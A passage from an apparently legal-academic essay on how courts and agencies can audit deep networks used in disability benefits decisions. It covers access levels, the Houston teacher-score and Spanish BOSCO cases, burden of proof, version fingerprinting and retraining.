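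This would give agencies a reason to test and spare judges from having to evaluate a network themselves. But it assumes that someone can define a sufficient audit, and audits combine methods of very different reliability. Any expert can repeat a postcode swap and get the same answer. A finding that the internal feature "northern clinic" drives refusals is much less certain, because the label may be wrong.

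Courts often have to judge evidence based on immature science. Since *Daubert* (1993), American federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence have asked, among other things, whether the method has been tested and how often it errs. Auditors can measure that error rate by testing the method on known-answer networks. If it found the planted criterion in 28 of 30 networks like the office's, a court can weigh that result even though researchers still disagree about the method in general. Proof that the auditor completed every prescribed step is much weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that any set of steps is sufficient.

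A court should therefore defer to individual findings and not to the audit as a whole. If an office has tested the effect of postcode by switching it in 3,000 claims, the court should give it some deference on postcode but none on letterheads, which it has not tested.

The claimant also needs a realistic chance to rebut the presumption. She has to identify a specific flaw, but the evidence is in a network she can't run. It would be fairer to presume a finding correct only if her own expert is allowed to reproduce it. Caputo provides for disclosure to a challenger's experts under a court's protective order, but he lists it among the remedies and does not make it a condition of deference.

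He also acknowledges that his proposal would fail if the effort of auditing grew in step with the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork. Postcode swaps support his proposal, since they take about the same effort however hard the network is to understand. Internal analysis does not support it, since experts have to study attribution graphs case by case and start again whenever a network is retrained.

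### Levels of access

The access that the office or its supplier gives an outside examiner limits what she can establish. Seth and Sankarapu rank levels of access, four of which matter here.

| Access | What the examiner can use | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | She submits cases and sees the scores | "Postcode changed this decision", or a limit on how often it does |
| Documents | Training data, code, test records, design papers | "The office tested for this", or "the old files link weak findings to the north" |
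| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as activations, but not all the weights | "This layer contains information about the clinic" |
| White-box | All weights and internal activity | "The clinic affects the score through this direction", and for small networks a proof about every possible input |

For some questions, outputs are more useful than documents, although the scale ranks documents higher. An examiner can tell network A from network B by running one well-chosen claim, but not by reading a thousand pages of documents. Documents help her choose that claim, since a table of clinics and findings would show which combination the old files lack. An authority that can negotiate only limited access should therefore ask for unlimited test runs and the training data before it asks for activations.

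No level, not even white-box access, supports the claim that a large network uses no criteria beyond those in the file.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access required to produce the evidence a rule accepts and the access independent examiners can get. They examined seven laws and policies closely and found a gap in each for at least some claims. These findings rest on ratings they assigned by their own judgment and concern safety claims about advanced AI. They may therefore overstate the problem for a benefits office, whose most urgent questions can be answered from the system's outputs alone.

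### The Houston teachers' scores

Two well-known cases show what courts do when an authority keeps a program closed. Neither concerned a deep network.

Houston's school district rated teachers by comparing their pupils' progress in test scores with the state average, using a statistical model from the software company SAS. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the software secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. Neither the teachers nor their expert, who had much greater access, could recalculate the scores. Correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

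The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to proceed. It relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and had no chance to retest the samples. The controllers had needed more than a general description of the laboratory's methods, and the court found that the teachers likewise needed more than a general description of the model. It held that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", and it did not order SAS to reveal anything.

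The court rejected the teachers' other argument, that the scores were too biased and unstable to have any rational connection with good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. For the procedural claim, it had defined accuracy narrowly, as the correct application of the supplier's own method to the right data. A benefits office with a frozen network and a complete log could easily meet that standard, since every rerun would return 0.80. The claimant could confirm the arithmetic this way, but not whether 0.80 rests on a lawful criterion.

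The opinion came before any trial, and the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, create a panel to discuss teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

### BOSCO and the limits of source code

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, the program returns a green or red flag, and the company has to follow it. A person who doesn't meet the conditions isn't told why. Civio (2025), a foundation that monitors public institutions, first demanded the source code in 2018. The foundation believed the program wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

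In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered a ministry to disclose a program's source code, reversing two courts that had let the ministry release only the technical specification and test results. The government had argued, based on a report from its cryptology centre, that publishing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious. The court replied that if a risk common to all programs were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain code, and that outside scrutiny can also improve security. The court gave copyright little weight because it mainly exists to reward creators, and the state had written this program itself to perform a public task. The court suggested that confidentiality undertakings or a ban on redistribution could limit any harm.

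It also held that the ministry's explanation of how the program worked was not enough, because only the code would allow an exact comparison with the statute.

That reasoning fits a program whose code is meant to translate legal rules. The source code of a deep network contains instructions to multiply, add and apply an activation function, and it would be identical for networks A and B, which differ only in their weights. Even with the weights, nobody could compare the network with the statute line by line, so an expert would have to run tests. The ruling is meant to let outsiders check a program against the law, which supports giving them the weights and permission to run the network, but a court would have to extend the ruling to require this.

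An office could also object to disclosure on grounds that failed or did not arise in BOSCO. A private supplier has a stronger interest in its copyright than a ministry does. BOSCO's code contained no personal data, but a network trained on medical reports can retain fragments of them in its weights.

### Secrets, closed hearings and the burden of proof

Much of the conflict over secrets disappears if the dispute is about the network's behaviour. The claimant's expert can find out whether postcode changes decisions by submitting claims with altered postcodes and comparing the scores, without seeing the weights. Someone who submitted enough cases could build a copy of the network, but a judge can limit the number, and a few thousand are plenty to test a single property of the network.

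If the expert does need the weights, the court can let him examine them on the supplier's premises or under a protective order. In some countries it can also hold part of the hearing without the claimant. Errors may then go unnoticed, because she may be the only person who knows that the report in her file describes another patient. The court should therefore keep only the weights and code secret, and let her see her own data, the values the network received and the test results. The CJEU's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet* allows this, since a court or supervisory authority decides how much she may see.

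An office can avoid most of these arguments when it buys the network. The contract can give auditors and courts access, and it can require the vendor to deposit a copy of each version with a third party and give notice of every update. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights, and an authority with purchasing power can refuse to buy such a system.

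A claimant normally has to show that a decision was unlawful. If that rule applied even when nobody could explain the score, it would reward an office for knowing little about its network. Courts have shifted the burden in several ways. In Italy, the ministry's inability to explain was itself a defect, and in *Bridges* the police could not use a supplier's secrecy to excuse their failure to check for bias. EU equality law has a more general rule. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women on average earn less, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate. By analogy, if a claimant showed that northerners fare worse than others with similar findings, the office could have to prove that there was a lawful reason.

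Shifting the burden should not automatically entitle her to the benefit, because an unexplained score doesn't show that she is unable to work. Usually, an official who does not see the score should decide her claim again. If the office can't rerun her claim because it deleted the log, the missing evidence should not count in the office's favor.

### Showing that the audited model is the one in use

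An audit of version 4.2 doesn't help a claimant who was refused under version 4.3. The usual safeguard is a digital fingerprint, which the auditor calculates from the network's weights and deposits with an outside body together with a copy of the network. The office's system logs the current version's fingerprint beside every score.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the log contains the right value. To check that the audited network produced the scores, the auditor can run a random sample of logged claims through the deposited copy and compare the results with the logged scores. If another version had scored 1 per cent of claims, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The log needs to contain unrounded scores, because two versions whose scores both round to 0.80 will usually differ in later decimal places. Small differences can also arise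 because another type of computer rounds numbers differently, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

The fingerprint has to cover the weights, the threshold, the program that converts reports into numbers, and the instructions given to a language model. A change to any of the last three can change decisions without changing the weights. For example, if the office lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45, claims that scored 0.48 now fail.

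When a commercial model runs on the supplier's computers, the office may have no weights to fingerprint, but it can submit the same few hundred test claims every week. If the scores shift by more than random variation would explain, something has changed. Stable scores are weaker evidence that the model is the same, because the supplier may have altered how it treats claims outside the test set.

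### How retraining makes a correct file false

Suppose the office retrains its network with one more year of claims and compares both versions on the same 1,000 files. The figures are invented, but such a result is possible because weak findings and northern postcodes mostly appear together in the old files.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with officials' decisions | 91.0 per cent | 91.2 per cent |
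| Claims refused | 300 | 300 |
| Northern claims refused | 180 | 180 |
| Decisions that change with different medical findings | 210 | 120 |
| Decisions that change with a different postcode | 4 | 70 |

The statement in the old file that postcode hardly mattered was correct. It is false for the new version, even though the purpose, inputs and refusal rate are unchanged and accuracy has improved slightly.

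The agency would catch this if it applied all of Caputo's test for a material change. He looks at whether an update changes the outcomes, the factors that drive them, the effects on different populations or the structure of the model. Here only the factors have changed. Caputo says this matters because claimants need to know which evidence counts. If an update shifts weight from work history to medical evidence, they should prepare their cases differently, even if the office refuses as many people as before. After a material change, the agency would update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect, but it would not go through the full procedure for a new regulation.

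He suggests detecting a shift in the factors by comparing the network's activations on a fixed set of cases before and after retraining. That is likely to raise false alarms, because a network trained from a new random start can distribute the same work differently among its units, which changes its activations even if its criteria stay the same. Repeating the same interventions on both versions, as in the last two rows of the table, is a more direct test.

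A file can also become false while the weights stay frozen. The office should repeat its intervention tests after any of these events:

- Engineers change the weights, the programs that prepare the inputs, or the threshold.
- The office uses the scores for a new purpose.
- The claims change, perhaps because the northern clinic closes and its patients go elsewhere.
- The statute or the professional standard changes, so that a criterion the file correctly describes is no longer acceptable.
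- An appeal, a complaint or a change in how often officials overrule the network points to a property nobody has tested.
- Researchers find that a method the audit relied on gives wrong answers.

The office can run most of these tests automatically before a new version goes live and do a full audit only when results fall outside limits it set in advance. It should select some new claims for each round of tests and not show them to the engineers, who could otherwise adjust the network until it passed on the claims they already knew.
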